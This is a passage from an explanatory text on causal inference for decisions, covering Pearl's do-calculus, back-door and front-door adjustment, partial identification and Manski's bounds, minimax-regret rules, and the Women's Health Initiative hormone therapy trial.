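In the last pattern, B is a collider, like the fallen front door in the burglary case. A single blocking variable blocks the whole path. Pearl calls two variables d-separated if every path between them is blocked. They are then independent, given the variables the analyst conditioned on, in any data the graph could generate.

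### The three rules

The doctor's case can illustrate all three. Suppose that she forms an inclination from the signs of severity and usually acts on it:

severity → inclination → drug, drug → recovery, severity → recovery

In the rules, X, Y, Z and W stand for sets of variables that don't overlap, and X and W may be empty.

Rule 1 drops an observation:

P(y | do(x), z, w) = P(y | do(x), w)

It applies if X and W block every path between Z and Y after the analyst deletes the arrows into X. This means that once someone has set X and observed W, Z carries no further information about Y. For example, if a hospital gives everyone the drug and knows how severe each case is, knowing the doctor's inclination won't improve its forecast of who will recover.

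Rule 2 exchanges an action for an observation:

P(y | do(x), do(z), w) = P(y | do(x), z, w)

The rule applies if X and W block every path between Z and Y after the analyst deletes the arrows into X and out of Z. The only paths left from Z to Y are back-door paths, which begin with an arrow pointing into Z. When those are blocked, observing that Z equals z gives the same forecast for Y as setting Z to z. For example, among equally severe cases, the recovery rate of the patients who happened to get the drug is the rate we would see if every patient got it.

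Rule 3 drops an action:

P(y | do(x), do(z), w) = P(y | do(x), w)

The third rule of do-calculus applies if X and W block every path between Z and Y after the analyst deletes the arrows into X and into Z. Setting Z then makes no difference to Y. For example, giving a patient the drug doesn't change how severe the illness was beforehand, so P(severity | do(drug)) = P(severity). However, the analyst keeps the arrows into any member of Z that still affects something in W after the arrows into X are deleted. When nobody has set that member, observing one of its effects is evidence about what caused it, and those causes may also influence Y.

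Huang and Valtorta (2006), in *Pearl's Calculus of Intervention Is Complete*, show that rule 1 is redundant. Whenever it applies, an analyst can replace the observation z with do(z) by rule 2 and then drop do(z) by rule 3. *Statistical Causality from a Decision-Theoretic Perspective* (2014) derives the rules without graphs, from statements of conditional independence that include extra variables recording whether anyone has intervened. These variables are much like the variable I in Meek and Glymour's treatment of the smoking lesion.

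### The back-door formula

Let C be a set of recorded variables that meets two conditions: X affects none of them, and together they block every back-door path from X to Y. Then the back-door formula holds:

P(y | do(x)) = Σ_c P(y | x, c) × P(c)

The derivation has the same three steps as the one for kidney surgery, where C was stone size. Rule 2 lets us replace P(y | do(x), c) with P(y | x, c) because C blocks the back-door paths. Rule 3 lets us replace P(c | do(x)) with P(c) because X does not affect C.

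C doesn't have to include the confounder. In the doctor's case, the only back-door path runs from the drug through her inclination and severity to recovery, and conditioning on her inclination blocks it. So she could leave severity out of her records if she noted her inclination before each decision. With the recovery rates already worked out for each inclination, the formula gives 0.5 × 48% + 0.5 × 72% = 60% under do(drug) and 0.5 × 37% + 0.5 × 73% = 55% under do(no drug), the same as adjusting for severity.

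We can use the formula only if the data contain every combination that appears in it. If the doctor always follows her inclination, she never withholds the drug from a patient she is inclined to give it to, so we can't calculate the 37% from any records. Her notes would help only if she sometimes acted against her inclination for reasons unrelated to the patient, such as the pharmacy running out of the drug.

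### The front-door formula

An effect can be computed from the data even if a confounder is unmeasured and no measured variable blocks the path through it. Pearl's example is smoking and lung cancer. Suppose that an unobserved gene causes both a craving for nicotine and lung cancer, but that smoking can cause cancer only by depositing tar in the lungs. Measuring tar would then be enough to compute the effect of smoking on cancer.

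Here is an invented case with the same structure. Some people take a dietary supplement (X), which can raise the level of a nutrient in the blood (M), which in turn can improve their health a year later (Y). Unrecorded habits (U) influence both who takes the supplement and who stays healthy:

X → M → Y, U → X, U → Y

The method requires that X affect Y only through M, that no back-door path from X to M be open, and that X block every back-door path from M to Y. The graph meets all three requirements, and the derivation is below.

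1. Find the effect of the supplement on the blood level. After the analyst deletes the arrow out of X, the only path from X to M is X ← U → Y ← M, which is blocked because Y is a collider. Rule 2 therefore gives P(m | do(x)) = P(m | x).
2. Find the effect of the blood level on health. The only back-door path is M ← X ← U → Y, and conditioning on X blocks it. The back-door formula gives P(y | do(m)) = Σ_x′ P(y | m, x′) × P(x′), where x′ runs over both taking the supplement and not taking it.
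3. Put the two together. By ordinary probability, P(y | do(x)) = Σ_m P(y | do(x), m) × P(m | do(x)). The second factor is already known from step 1, but the first still contains do(x), and the unrecorded habits prevent rule 2 from removing it directly.
4. Take a detour. Rule 2, used in reverse, turns the observed m into an action: P(y | do(x), m) = P(y | do(x), do(m)). This is allowed because no path between M and Y survives once the arrows into X and out of M have gone.
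5. Drop do(x) by rule 3. The supplement affects health only through the blood level, which is now fixed, so P(y | do(x), do(m)) = P(y | do(m)), which step 2 has already expressed without a do().

Substituting these results into step 3 gives the front-door formula:

P(y | do(x)) = Σ_m P(m | x) × Σ_x′ P(y | m, x′) × P(x′)

Suppose that half of the people in the data take the supplement and that the records look like this:

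| | Take it | Don't take it |
|---|---|---|
| Have an adequate blood level | 80% | 20% |
| Healthy a year later, if the level is adequate | 60% | 40% |
| Healthy a year later, if the level is low | 50% | 30% |

The raw comparison is flattering to the supplement:

P(healthy | takes it) = 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.58

P(healthy | doesn't) = 0.2 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.32

The difference is 0.26. For the causal effect, we first need the effect of the blood level:

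P(healthy | do(adequate)) = 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.50

P(healthy | do(low)) = 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.40

Then we weight these by how often each level occurs with and without the supplement:

P(healthy | do(take it)) = 0.8 × 0.50 + 0.2 × 0.40 = 0.48

P(healthy | do(don't)) = 0.2 × 0.50 + 0.8 × 0.40 = 0.42

The causal effect is 0.06, less than a quarter of the raw difference. The supplement raises the chance of an adequate blood level by 0.6, and an adequate level raises the chance of good health by only 0.1.

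If a health service values a good outcome at 1 and a course of the supplement costs the equivalent of 0.10, supplying it appears to gain 0.16 per person on the raw figures. On the causal figures, expected utility is 0.48 − 0.10 = 0.38 with the supplement and 0.42 without it, so supplying it loses 0.04 per person.

### When no derivation exists

In 1995 Pearl left open whether his three rules could derive every identifiable effect. Huang and Valtorta proved in 2006 that they can, as did Shpitser and Pearl (2006) independently in *Identification of Joint Interventional Distributions in Recursive Semi-Markovian Causal Models*. This property, which logicians call completeness, means that if no sequence of the rules removes the do(), no other method will succeed unless it adds an assumption that isn't in the graph. An algorithm finds the formula if there is one and otherwise reports failure.

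The simplest graph in which it fails has one arrow from action to outcome and an unrecorded common cause of both:

X → Y, U → X, U → Y

Shpitser and Pearl (2008), in *Complete Identification Methods for the Causal Hierarchy*, call this the bow arc graph. The doctor's original records are an example, with severity as U. To prove that an effect isn't identifiable, it is enough to describe two models that fit the same graph and produce the same data but disagree about the effect. The two stories about her drug do exactly that. (In the coin-tossing story severity has no influence, but the graph permits this, since an arrow allows an effect without requiring one.)

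The supplement graph is a bow with one more variable recorded, between the action and the outcome. Pearl notes that recording such a variable can make an effect identifiable and never makes identification harder, whereas adding an arrow to a graph can prevent identification but never help it. He also notes that the effect of X on Y is not identifiable if X shares an unrecorded common cause with something it directly affects on the way to Y. This would be true of the supplement example if people with healthy habits also got more of the nutrient from sunlight or food, which is quite plausible.

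The effect of a plan can be identified from the data even when the effect of one action in it is not. Shpitser (2023), in *When does the ID algorithm fail?*, corrects a published criterion that had implied otherwise. His counterexample is a graph in which the effect of setting two variables together is identified, but the effect of setting one of them alone is not. A decision maker therefore needs to check the whole plan, not just its parts. The correction doesn't change the algorithm or affect its completeness.

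### What a derivation guarantees

A derivation guarantees that the formula is right if the graph is right. Pearl states that the assumptions in the graph usually can't be tested in an observational study, and the supplement data show how much can depend on them.

Two accounts could each produce every number in the table. In the first, half of the population has a hidden trait, exactly the people with the trait take the supplement, and health depends on the blood level and the trait. The effect is then 0.06, and the supplement isn't worth its cost. In the second, there is no hidden trait, and the supplement improves health in another way besides raising the blood level. The raw comparison then gives the causal effect, 0.26, and the supplement is well worth buying.

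The data can still rule out some graphs. At the same blood level, people who take the supplement are 20 percentage points more likely to be healthy than people who don't. If the graph had no hidden confounder and no second route from supplement to health, this difference would be zero, because conditioning on the blood level would block the only path. So at least one of the two must be present, but the table doesn't show which.

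Critics can also use a derivation to find which assumptions are worth attacking. Pearl borrows an example from the statistician William Cochran about farmers who fumigate their soil to kill eelworms and grow more oats. The farmers insist on choosing which plots to fumigate, and they choose based on last year's eelworm population, which nobody measured. That population is also correlated with the number of birds and other predators, which affects how many eelworms are left at the end of this season. Even so, researchers can identify the effect of fumigation on the harvest if they count the eelworms before treatment, after treatment and at the end of the season. The formula still holds if something unrecorded influences both the harvest and the count just after treatment, but not if something unrecorded influences both the harvest and the count at the end of the season. A reviewer of such a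 study should therefore focus on the second possibility.

Even with the right graph, an estimate needs a margin of error, and a front-door estimate combines the errors of several quantities.

### What randomisation replaces

The hardest part of a causal graph to defend is its account of why some people got the treatment and others didn't. A randomised trial replaces that account with random assignment. Rule 2 then applies without adjustment, so P(y | do(x)) = P(y | x), and researchers don't need to list or measure the confounders.

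Researchers can sometimes get the same benefit by randomising a different variable. They can't set a person's cholesterol directly, but they can randomise diet. Pearl shows that this identifies the effect of cholesterol on heart disease if diet affects the heart only through cholesterol and the effect of cholesterol would be identifiable in the graph with the arrows into diet removed. The second condition rules out unrecorded common causes of cholesterol and heart disease, unless the researchers can measure a variable through which cholesterol affects the heart.

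Trials still rest on assumptions, including no interference, which means that one participant's treatment doesn't change another's outcome. A trial of a course for job seekers might find that the course helps only because its graduates take jobs that other participants would have got. If the government then gave the course to everyone, employment might not rise. Even if both groups reported their outcomes correctly, the difference between them would not be the effect of offering the course nationwide.

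A trial also has to account for imperfect compliance. Suppose researchers randomly offer the supplement to half of a group, and 70% of those offered it take it. Randomizing the offer removes the arrows into the offer but not the arrow from habits to taking the supplement, so comparing takers with non-takers would bring back the original confounding. The standard remedy is an intention-to-treat analysis, which estimates the effect of the offer by comparing everyone who got it with everyone who didn't. If the supplement raises the chance of good health by 0.06 in everyone, and nobody takes it without an offer, the estimate should be about 0.7 × 0.06 = 0.042.

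That number understates the effect of taking the supplement, though it may be the right one for a health service deciding whether to offer it. Dividing by 0.7 recovers the 0.06 only because the example assumes that the effect is the same for everyone. Pearl points out that without an assumption like this, a trial with imperfect compliance doesn't identify the effect of the treatment itself, though the data do limit the values it can take.

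Finally, the comparison assumes complete follow-up, or at least that the people who drop out are like those who stay. Suppose a useless treatment is tested on two groups of 100, with 50 recoveries in each. If 20 of the treated patients who aren't recovering drop out, the researchers will see 50 recoveries among the remaining 80, or 62.5%, against 50% in the control group. Randomisation made the groups comparable at the start, but they stopped being comparable when those patients left.

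### Hormone therapy and heart disease

In the 1980s and 1990s, many doctors believed that taking hormones after menopause protected women's hearts. *Randomized Trials Built on Sand* reports that US prescriptions rose from 13.6 million in 1982 to 31.7 million in 1992. It also describes a 1998 analysis that pooled the observational studies. In that analysis, women who took oestrogen alone had 0.70 times the risk of coronary heart disease of women who took no hormones. Women who took oestrogen combined with progestin had 0.66 times the risk, with a 95% interval from 0.53 to 0.84.

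*Risks and Benefits of Estrogen Plus Progestin in Healthy Postmenopausal Women* (Writing Group for the Women's Health Initiative Investigators, 2002) reports the Women's Health Initiative's randomised trial of the combined pill. Forty US clinics recruited 16,608 women aged 50 to 79 who had not had a hysterectomy. A computer procedure assigned 8,506 of them to a daily tablet of oestrogen and progestin and 8,102 to an identical-looking placebo. The investigators planned to follow them for 8.5 years but stopped after an average of 5.2, when breast cancer figures crossed a limit set in advance and an index of overall health showed more harm than benefit.

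| Outcome | Hazard ratio (95% interval) | Change per 10,000 women per year |
|---|---|---|
| Coronary heart disease | 1.29 (1.02–1.63) | 7 more |
| Stroke | 1.41 (1.07–1.85) | 8 more |
| Blood clot in the lungs | 2.13 (1.39–3.25) | 8 more |
| Invasive breast cancer | 1.26 (1.00–1.59) | 8 more |
| Colorectal cancer | 0.63 (0.43–0.92) | 6 fewer |
| Hip fracture | 0.66 (0.45–0.98) | 5 fewer |

A hazard ratio of 1.29 means that women assigned to hormones developed heart disease at 1.29 times the rate of women assigned to placebo. The evidence that the pill harms the heart is not very strong, because the interval almost includes 1 and isn't adjusted for the investigators' repeated checks of several outcomes. *Effect of Hormone Replacement Therapy on Cardiovascular Outcomes*, which pooled ten randomised trials with 38,908 participants, found no effect on coronary events. But the trial is strong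 evidence against the protection that the observational studies had seemed to show. Without that protection, a healthy woman had little reason to take the pill to prevent disease. The harms were small on average for any one woman, but they outnumbered the benefits.

The trial had limitations too. The investigators analysed the women in their assigned groups, even though some of them had to stop taking the tablets under the protocol, for instance after a blood clot. They also did not know whether 583 of the women were still alive, about twice the number who developed heart disease during the trial. The missing women made up 3.6% of the hormone group and 3.4% of the placebo group. These similar losses are reassuring, but they don't prove that the missing women in the two groups had similar health.

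Confounding is one explanation for why the observational studies were so far off. *Assessing observational studies of medical treatments* suggests that women's ideas about youth and femininity influence who takes hormones, and that these ideas may go along with unmeasured differences in health. It cites one study whose results came close to those of the trials after the researchers adjusted for socioeconomic status.

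Another explanation is that the two designs estimated different effects. In 2008 the epidemiologist Miguel Hernán and colleagues reanalysed the Nurses' Health Study, a large observational study that had found a benefit, as if it were a trial. The original analysis had compared women who were currently taking hormones with women who had never taken them. Hernán's team instead compared women who started taking hormones with similar women who didn't start at that time, and kept each woman in her original group whatever she did later. Most of the apparent protection disappeared. The team attributed much of the remaining difference between the two designs' results to how long after menopause women had started hormones and how long the researchers had followed them.

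An invented example shows how the choice of comparison could matter so much. Suppose 10,000 women start hormones and 10,000 similar women don't, and 1,000 women in each group are vulnerable to heart attacks. In the first year, hormones raise the vulnerable women's risk of an attack from 10% to 30%. After that, hormones have no effect, and vulnerable women who haven't had an attack face a 10% risk each year.

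| | Start hormones | Don't start |
|---|---|---|
| Heart attacks in year 1 | 300 | 100 |
| Women with no attack so far | 9,700 | 9,900 |
| Of these, vulnerable | 700 | 900 |
| Heart attacks in year 2 | 70 (0.72%) | 90 (0.91%) |

The hormones did only harm, with 370 heart attacks over the two years among the women who started them and 190 among those who didn't. But a researcher who enrols healthy women at the start of the second year and compares current users with non-users will find a 21% lower risk among users. This is because the researcher has conditioned on being free of heart disease after a year, which both the hormones and vulnerability affect. Adjusting for diet or income would not correct this.

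There is some evidence of early harm in real patients. The Writing Group describes an earlier trial that tested the same pill in 2,763 women who already had heart disease. It found no overall effect but an apparent increase in risk during the first year. Some researchers then reanalyzed their observational data and found a similar early increase among women with existing heart disease, though not among apparently healthy women. So early harm may not explain the whole gap.

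*A systematic review and meta-analysis of effects of menopausal hormone therapy*, which covers 26 trials and 47 observational studies, found that the women in the trials were also older and had more underlying disease. In the observational studies, hormone users had 0.79 times the heart attack risk of non-users. Both kinds of study found that hormones raise the risk of blood clots in the veins. The trial's results could be right for the women who took part, whose average age was 63, and still not apply to a woman of 50.

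"Taking hormones" covered at least two actions, starting and continuing. A woman deciding whether to start needs P(heart disease | do(start)), while one who has taken them for five years without trouble needs P(heart disease | do(continue), five years without trouble). A comparison of current users with women who have never taken hormones is closer to the second probability, but doctors were using it to advise women who were deciding whether to start.

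## Choosing when the data leave a range of possible effects

The doctor's records fit both a helpful drug and a harmful one, so she can't decide from them whether to prescribe it. Suppose instead that her data and the assumptions she was willing to defend had left a range from 5 to 25 points in the drug's favour, and that the drug was cheap and free of side effects. The effect would still not be identified, but she would be justified in prescribing the drug, because she only needs to know which option is better and every value in the range favours the drug.

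The bounds of such a range are the lowest and highest effects compatible with the data and the assumptions made. An effect is partially identified when the data and assumptions narrow its possible values but don't determine a single one.

### Bounds without assumptions

In 1990, the economist Charles Manski showed how to use data alone to find the range of effects an action could have. The method, which Manski (2026) explains in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, works for any outcome with a lowest and a highest possible value.

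Suppose that half of a population took a treatment and 70% of them had a good outcome, compared with 50% of the untreated half. Nobody knows why some people took the treatment and others didn't. The data don't show a, the success rate that the untreated people would have had with the treatment, or b, the rate that the treated people would have had without it. Each could be anything from 0 to 1.

1. If everyone took the treatment, the success rate would be 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × a, which lies between 0.35 and 0.85.
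2. If nobody took it, the rate would be 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × b, which lies between 0.25 and 0.75.
3. The effect is the difference, 0.10 + 0.5 × (a − b). It is lowest at 0.35 − 0.75 = −0.40 and highest at 0.85 − 0.25 = 0.60.

Before anyone looked at the data, the effect could have been anything from −1 to 1. For an outcome of this kind, the data always halve that range, and the remaining range always includes zero. Data on who took a treatment and how they fared are therefore never enough to show that it helps on average. Showing that also requires an assumption, even if it is only that a coin toss decided who got the treatment.

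Stronger assumptions narrow the range of possible effects but make the inference less credible, a tradeoff Manski calls the Law of Decreasing Credibility. In one of his examples, the separate records of three clinicians give ranges of 0.4 to 0.7, 0.2 to 0.6 and 0.5 to 1 for the survival rate under a treatment. If we assume the three see similar patients, the true rate must lie in all three ranges, so it is between 0.5 and 0.6. That answer may be wrong if they see different kinds of patients.

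Another possible assumption is that the treatment harms nobody, meaning that everyone who would do well without it would also do well with it. Then a is at least 0.5 and b is at most 0.7, so the effect is at least 0.10 + 0.5 × (0.5 − 0.7) = 0. The upper bound stays at 0.60. The effect is still far from identified, but if the treatment is free, treating everyone is at least as good as any alternative wherever the effect lies in the range. Decision theorists say that treating everyone dominates the other options.

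The assumption is strong, though. Many doctors would have made it about the hormone pill that turned out to cause blood clots. Even if it holds, treating everyone no longer dominates once a course costs the equivalent of 0.05 successes, because the net benefit then runs from −0.05 to 0.55.

### Choosing inside the range

Without the no-harm assumption, the effect could be anywhere from −0.40 to 0.60. One way to choose is the minimax-regret rule, which picks the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. Regret is how far the chosen option's result falls short of the best option's result in the same state of the world.

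Let z be the share of people who get the treatment, picked at random.

1. If the treatment helps, it would have been best to treat everyone. Leaving out a share 1 − z costs at most 0.60 × (1 − z).
2. If it harms, it would have been best to treat nobody. Treating a share z costs at most 0.40 × z.
3. Raising z lowers the first figure and raises the second, so the larger of the two is smallest where they are equal: 0.60 × (1 − z) = 0.40 × z. This gives z = 0.60 and a worst regret of 0.24.

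If the decision maker has to treat everybody or nobody, the worst regret is 0.40 for treating everybody and 0.60 for treating nobody, so the minimax-regret rule is to treat everybody. Manski's *Econometrics For Decision Making* (2019) gives the general formulas for bounds without assumptions. If z is the share of people the rule treats when splitting is allowed, the worst regret is z(1 − z) with splitting and the smaller of z and 1 − z without it. His *Statistical inference for statistical decisions* (2019) shows that, in this setting, the minimax-regret rule with splitting gives everyone the same treatment only if that treatment dominates.

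Manski defends splitting patients between the options as a form of diversification. Treating everyone or treating nobody could be a large mistake, while a split ensures that some patients get the worse option but prevents all of them from getting it. A random split is also a randomised trial, so next year's decision maker will know more. However, a health service may find it hard to justify giving different treatments to patients it can't tell apart.

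A Bayesian decision maker instead assigns probabilities to the possible values of a and b and maximises expected utility, which here depends only on the expected values of a and b. If she expects a and b to be equal, the expected effect is 0.10 and she treats everyone. If she suspects that healthier people sought out the treatment, she might expect a to be 0.40 and b to be 0.65. The expected effect is then −0.025 and she treats nobody. She has no reason to treat only some people unless she wants to learn from the result.

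A third rule, maximin, is to choose the option with the best worst case. The success rate is at least 0.35 if everyone is treated and at least 0.25 if nobody is, so maximin also means treating everyone.

| Rule | Choice in the example | Main objection |
|---|---|---|
| Highest expected utility | Everyone, if a and b have equal expected values | Depends on beliefs that the data can't check |
| Maximin | Everyone | Ignores everything except the worst case |
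| Minimax regret | 60% of people | An extra option that nobody picks can change the choice |

The objection to minimax regret is that adding an option can reverse its choice between two others, even when the new option isn't chosen. Suppose that option A yields 10 if one theory is true and 0 if its rival is, while option B yields 4 and 5. The worst regret is 5 for A and 6 for B, so the rule picks A. If we add option C, which yields 0 and 9, the worst regrets become 9 for A, 6 for B and 10 for C. The rule now picks B, although C has the largest worst regret of the three. Manski calls the choices these rules recommend reasonable, but doesn't claim that any of the rules finds the optimal choice, which would require knowing the true state.

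The rules can lead to opposite choices on real data. Manski and Daniel Nagin studied young male offenders in Utah, where judges sent 11% to residential confinement. In the next two years, 23% of the confined offenders and 41% of the others committed no new offence. The raw comparison therefore favours confining nobody. Without assumptions about how offenders would have fared under the other sentence, however, the success rate could be anywhere from 3% to 92% if everyone were confined, and from 36% to 47% if nobody were. The first range is wider because so few offenders were confined. The worst regret is 45 percentage points for confining everyone and 55 for confining nobody, so minimax regret favours confinement if one policy must apply to all. Maximin favours confining nobody, because its lowest possible success rate is 36% rather than 3%.

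Confinement wins because judges chose it so seldom that the data barely limit how successful it could be. The calculation also leaves out the harm to the offender and the expense to the state. Counting these as a loss of as little as 0.06 of a success per offender would reverse the result. A decision maker who finds the original result absurd probably has beliefs about confinement that she should include in the bounds or in a Bayesian calculation.

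### When the bounds come from a sample

So far, we have assumed that the decision maker knows the population success rates exactly. If she has only a sample, she needs a rule that specifies a choice for each possible dataset. Recent work shows that the standard ways of judging such rules have problems when the effect is only partially identified.

In *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification*, Montiel Olea, Qiu and Stoye (2025) study a policy maker who uses normally distributed estimates to decide whether to replace the status quo. Every decision rule in their setting passes the weakest standard test, admissibility, which rejects a rule only if another does at least as well in every state of the world and better in some. Maximin keeps the status quo whatever the data show, because it ranks rules by their worst case before the data arrive, and the new policy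 does harm in some states. If the range of possible effects is wide enough, infinitely many rules minimise the largest regret. All of these rules randomise for some data, and they can recommend quite different policies on the same data. Montiel Olea, Qiu and Stoye suggest using the one that randomises least often.

*Optimal Decision Rules Under Partial Identification* (Yata, 2023) derives a minimax-regret rule that gives a definite answer when the range of possible effects is narrow compared with the sampling error and randomises when it is wide. Yata applies the rule to a programme in Burkina Faso that built primary schools in 132 villages, chosen from 293 by a score. Comparing villages just above and just below the cutoff shows the effect of a school only near the cutoff. To bound the effect in villages further down the list, Yata assumes a limit on how fast average enrolment can change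 with the score. For plausible values of that limit, his rule implies that building schools in the top 20% of the villages that missed out would not be cost-effective.

Kitagawa, Lee and Qiu (2023), in *Treatment Choice, Mean Square Regret and Partial Identification*, penalise large regrets more heavily by squaring them. Their rule always treats a fraction of people, even when the effect is identified. With t for the estimate divided by its standard error, the fraction is

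exp(2kt) / (exp(2kt) + 1)

where k is 1.23 for an identified effect and smaller for a partially identified one. At t = 2, the rule treats 99% of people if the effect is identified. If the range is wide enough to bring k down to 0.5, it treats 88%. As the range widens, the share moves towards half.

A hospital could not yet use this theory as it stands. In *Statistical Decisions and Partial Identification*, Qiu and Stoye (2026) work through an imagined policy experiment and concede that applying the theory takes some leaps of faith. In *Local Asymptotics for Treatment Choice with Partial Identification*, Montiel Olea, Qiu and Stoye (2026) offer approximately optimal rules for problems where exact ones are hard to find. Anyone using these results still has to specify how wide the range of possible effects is, which depends on assumptions about things nobody observed.

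### A wrong number on the right side of the threshold

Most firms and hospitals have to make decisions using biased estimates. In *Causal Decision Making and Causal Effect Estimation Are Not the Same*, Fernández-Loría and Provost (2021) point out that choosing an action and estimating its effect require different standards of accuracy. Suppose a firm will send a customer an offer whenever it raises the chance of a purchase by at least 1 percentage point. The firm needs to know only whether the effect is at least that large. If it estimates an effect of 8 points when the true effect is 3, the estimate is badly wrong, but the firm still makes the right decision because both numbers are above 1.

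A biased estimate can lead to the right choice more often than an unbiased one. Suppose the true effect is 3 points, and the firm can use either a small experiment or a large set of confounded sales records. If the errors are normally distributed, the chances of a mistake are as follows.

| Source | Average estimate | Standard error | Chance of wrongly withholding the offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small experiment | 3.0 | 2.0 | 16% |
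| Sales records, mild bias | 2.0 | 0.5 | 2% |
| Sales records, severe bias | 0.5 | 0.5 | 84% |

If the bias is mild, the firm is less likely to make a mistake using the sales records than using the experiment, because the records are much less noisy. Collecting more records would reduce the risk further. But more records would make the firm more certain of the wrong answer if the bias is severe.

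Fernández-Loría and Provost also tested a model that didn't estimate an effect. They used data on nearly 14 million internet users, 85% of whom an advertising platform had randomly chosen to see an advert. One model estimated how much the advert raised each user's chance of a purchase or other desired response. The other, trained only on users who hadn't seen the advert, predicted who would respond without seeing it. On held-out users, targeting by the second model did at least as well at any given level of spending. This result comes from one dataset, and the method would fail badly in a market where the most likely buyers are people whom an advert can't influence.

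*Causal Scoring* (Fernández-Loría and Loría, 2022) describes what a score has to get right to guide decisions about whom to treat. If the decision maker can treat only the 1,000 people who would gain most, it is enough for the score to rank people by the size of their effects. If she wants to treat everyone whose effect exceeds some cost, it is enough that some cutoff on the score separates those people from the rest, though she still has to find that cutoff. Both conditions are weaker than identification, but they are still causal assumptions that someone has to defend. For example, a firm that uses its sales records because the bias is "probably mild" is making a claim about unrecorded causes.

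### How much hidden confounding would reverse the choice

A decision maker can use sensitivity analysis to work out how large the bias would have to be to change her decision, even though she can't determine its actual size from the data.

In the earlier example, the success rates were 70% with the treatment and 50% without it. If there is no hidden confounding, the untreated people would have done as well with the treatment as the treated people did, so a = 0.7. Likewise b = 0.5, and the effect is 0.20. But the two groups may differ in ways that nobody recorded. Let d be the largest gap that these differences could produce between the groups' success rates if both got the same option. Then a can be anywhere within d of 0.7 and b within d of 0.5, so the effect lies between 0.20 − d and 0.20 + d.

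Treating everyone is therefore safe if d is at most 0.20, or at most 0.15 if the treatment costs the equivalent of 0.05 successes. When d is 0.30, the effect lies between −0.10 and 0.50, and if the treatment is free, the minimax-regret choice is to treat 83% of people.

The decision maker can compare these figures with the effect of a measured confounder. In the kidney-stone study, differences in stone size would have made the two groups' success rates differ by about 10 percentage points even if both had undergone the same operation. That was enough to reverse a raw difference of 5 points. An unrecorded factor would need to be about twice as influential as stone size to reverse a difference of 20 points. A reviewer who thinks the choice is wrong should be able to suggest such a factor.

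Montiel Olea and colleagues (2025) also ask how much confounding there can be before a policy maker should start to hedge, but for sampled data. Their threshold is higher than that of an earlier method, which calculates how much confounding would overturn the finding itself. A policy maker can therefore sometimes adopt a policy outright even when the evidence for its benefit is no longer conclusive.

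### Deciding whether to act now

When the uncertainty comes down to whether an action will help or harm, there is a simple threshold. Let p be the probability that the action helps, and measure the gain and the loss against the best alternative. Acting has the higher expected utility if

p × gain > (1 − p) × loss

which rearranges to

p > loss / (loss + gain)

An action that gains 10 if it works and loses 30 if it doesn't is worth taking only if its probability of working is above 30/(10 + 30), or 75%. If the gain and the loss are equal, the probability only has to be above 50%. The same calculation applies to a company deciding whether to release an AI model.

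A fixed standard of proof can't be right for every decision. Demanding a 95% probability of benefit makes sense if the possible loss is 19 times the possible gain, but is too cautious if the loss is smaller relative to the gain. Medical researchers commonly recommend a new treatment only if a trial rejects, at the 5% level, the hypothesis that it is no better than the old one. This test isn't the same as requiring a 95% probability of benefit, and Manski objects that it ignores the sizes of the gain and the loss. It also usually allows a 10% to 20% chance of missing a better treatment but only a 5% chance of adopting one that is no better, an imbalance that the theory of testing doesn't justify.

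The decision maker can also wait for more evidence, and she can calculate the value of doing so. Suppose that p is 0.7 in the example with a gain of 10 and a loss of 30. Acting now has an expected value of 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 30 = −2, so she shouldn't act. But suppose she could first run a study that comes out favourable 90% of the time if the action helps and 20% of the time if it harms.

1. The action helps and the study is favourable with probability 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63.
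2. The action harms and the study is favourable with probability 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06.
3. After a favourable result, the probability that the action helps is 0.63/0.69, or 91%, so she acts. After an unfavourable one it is 23%, so she doesn't.
4. Her expected value with the study is 0.63 × 10 − 0.06 × 30 = 4.5, compared with 0 for doing nothing.

She should run the study if its cost plus whatever people lose while they wait is less than 4.5. If p had started at 0.9, acting at once would have been worth 6 and running the study first would have been worth 7.5, so the study would have added only 1.5.

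Evidence that can't change the decision has no value here. Suppose a cheaper study comes out favourable 80% of the time if the action helps and 70% of the time if it harms. A favourable result would raise p from 70% to just under 73%, still below the threshold, so she would do nothing whatever the result. Extra records from a confounded source often don't help either. They make the estimate of each bound more precise without moving the bounds closer together, so if the bounds lie well on either side of zero, choosing an action remains as hard as before. A trial, or a record of the missing confounder, could be very valuable.

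### When a perfect trial still leaves a range

A trial with full compliance and no dropouts identifies the average effect. Whether that is enough depends on what the decision maker cares about.

Suppose that 60% of people succeed with a treatment and 50% succeed without it. The average effect is 0.10. Both of these populations would produce exactly that result:

| | Nobody harmed | Many harmed |
|---|---|---|
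| Succeed either way | 50% | 10% |
| Succeed only with the treatment | 10% | 50% |
| Succeed only without the treatment | 0% | 40% |
| Fail either way | 40% | 0% |

The treatment helps the people in the second row and harms those in the third. The share helped exceeds the share harmed by 10 percentage points, because that difference is the average effect. The share harmed can't exceed 40%, since only 40% of people fail with the treatment. So the trial results are consistent with the treatment harming anywhere from 0% to 40% of people. A larger trial of the same kind wouldn't narrow this range, because nobody can observe the same person's outcome under both options.

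If a person harmed counts as much as a person helped, the treatment is worth 0.10 per person whatever share it harms. If each person harmed counts twice, the treatment is worth (share helped) − 2 × (share harmed), which is 0.10 minus the share harmed. This could be anywhere from +0.10 to −0.30, so the trial doesn't settle the choice. *Probabilities of Causation in Nondeterministic Causal Models* (2026) divides the average effect by the upper bound on harm to get the largest extra weight on harm at which treatment is justified whatever the true share harmed. Here that is 0.10/0.40 = 0.25, so treatment is justified throughout the range only if a person harmed counts at most 1.25 times as much as a person helped.

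*Personalized Decision Making* (Mueller and Pearl, 2022) argues that patients and doctors should care about these shares. Two painkillers can have the same average effect on survival even if one never affects survival and the other saves 10% of patients and kills another 10%. Most people would want to know which one they were taking. Mueller and Pearl show that data on what people choose for themselves can help distinguish such cases.

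In their main example, a trial finds that 49% of patients survive a deadly disease with a drug and 21% survive without it, for both men and women. In a survey of patients who were free to choose, 70% of each sex took the drug. The survival rate among men was 70% both for those who took it and for those who didn't. Among women, 27% of those who took it survived, compared with 70% of those who didn't.

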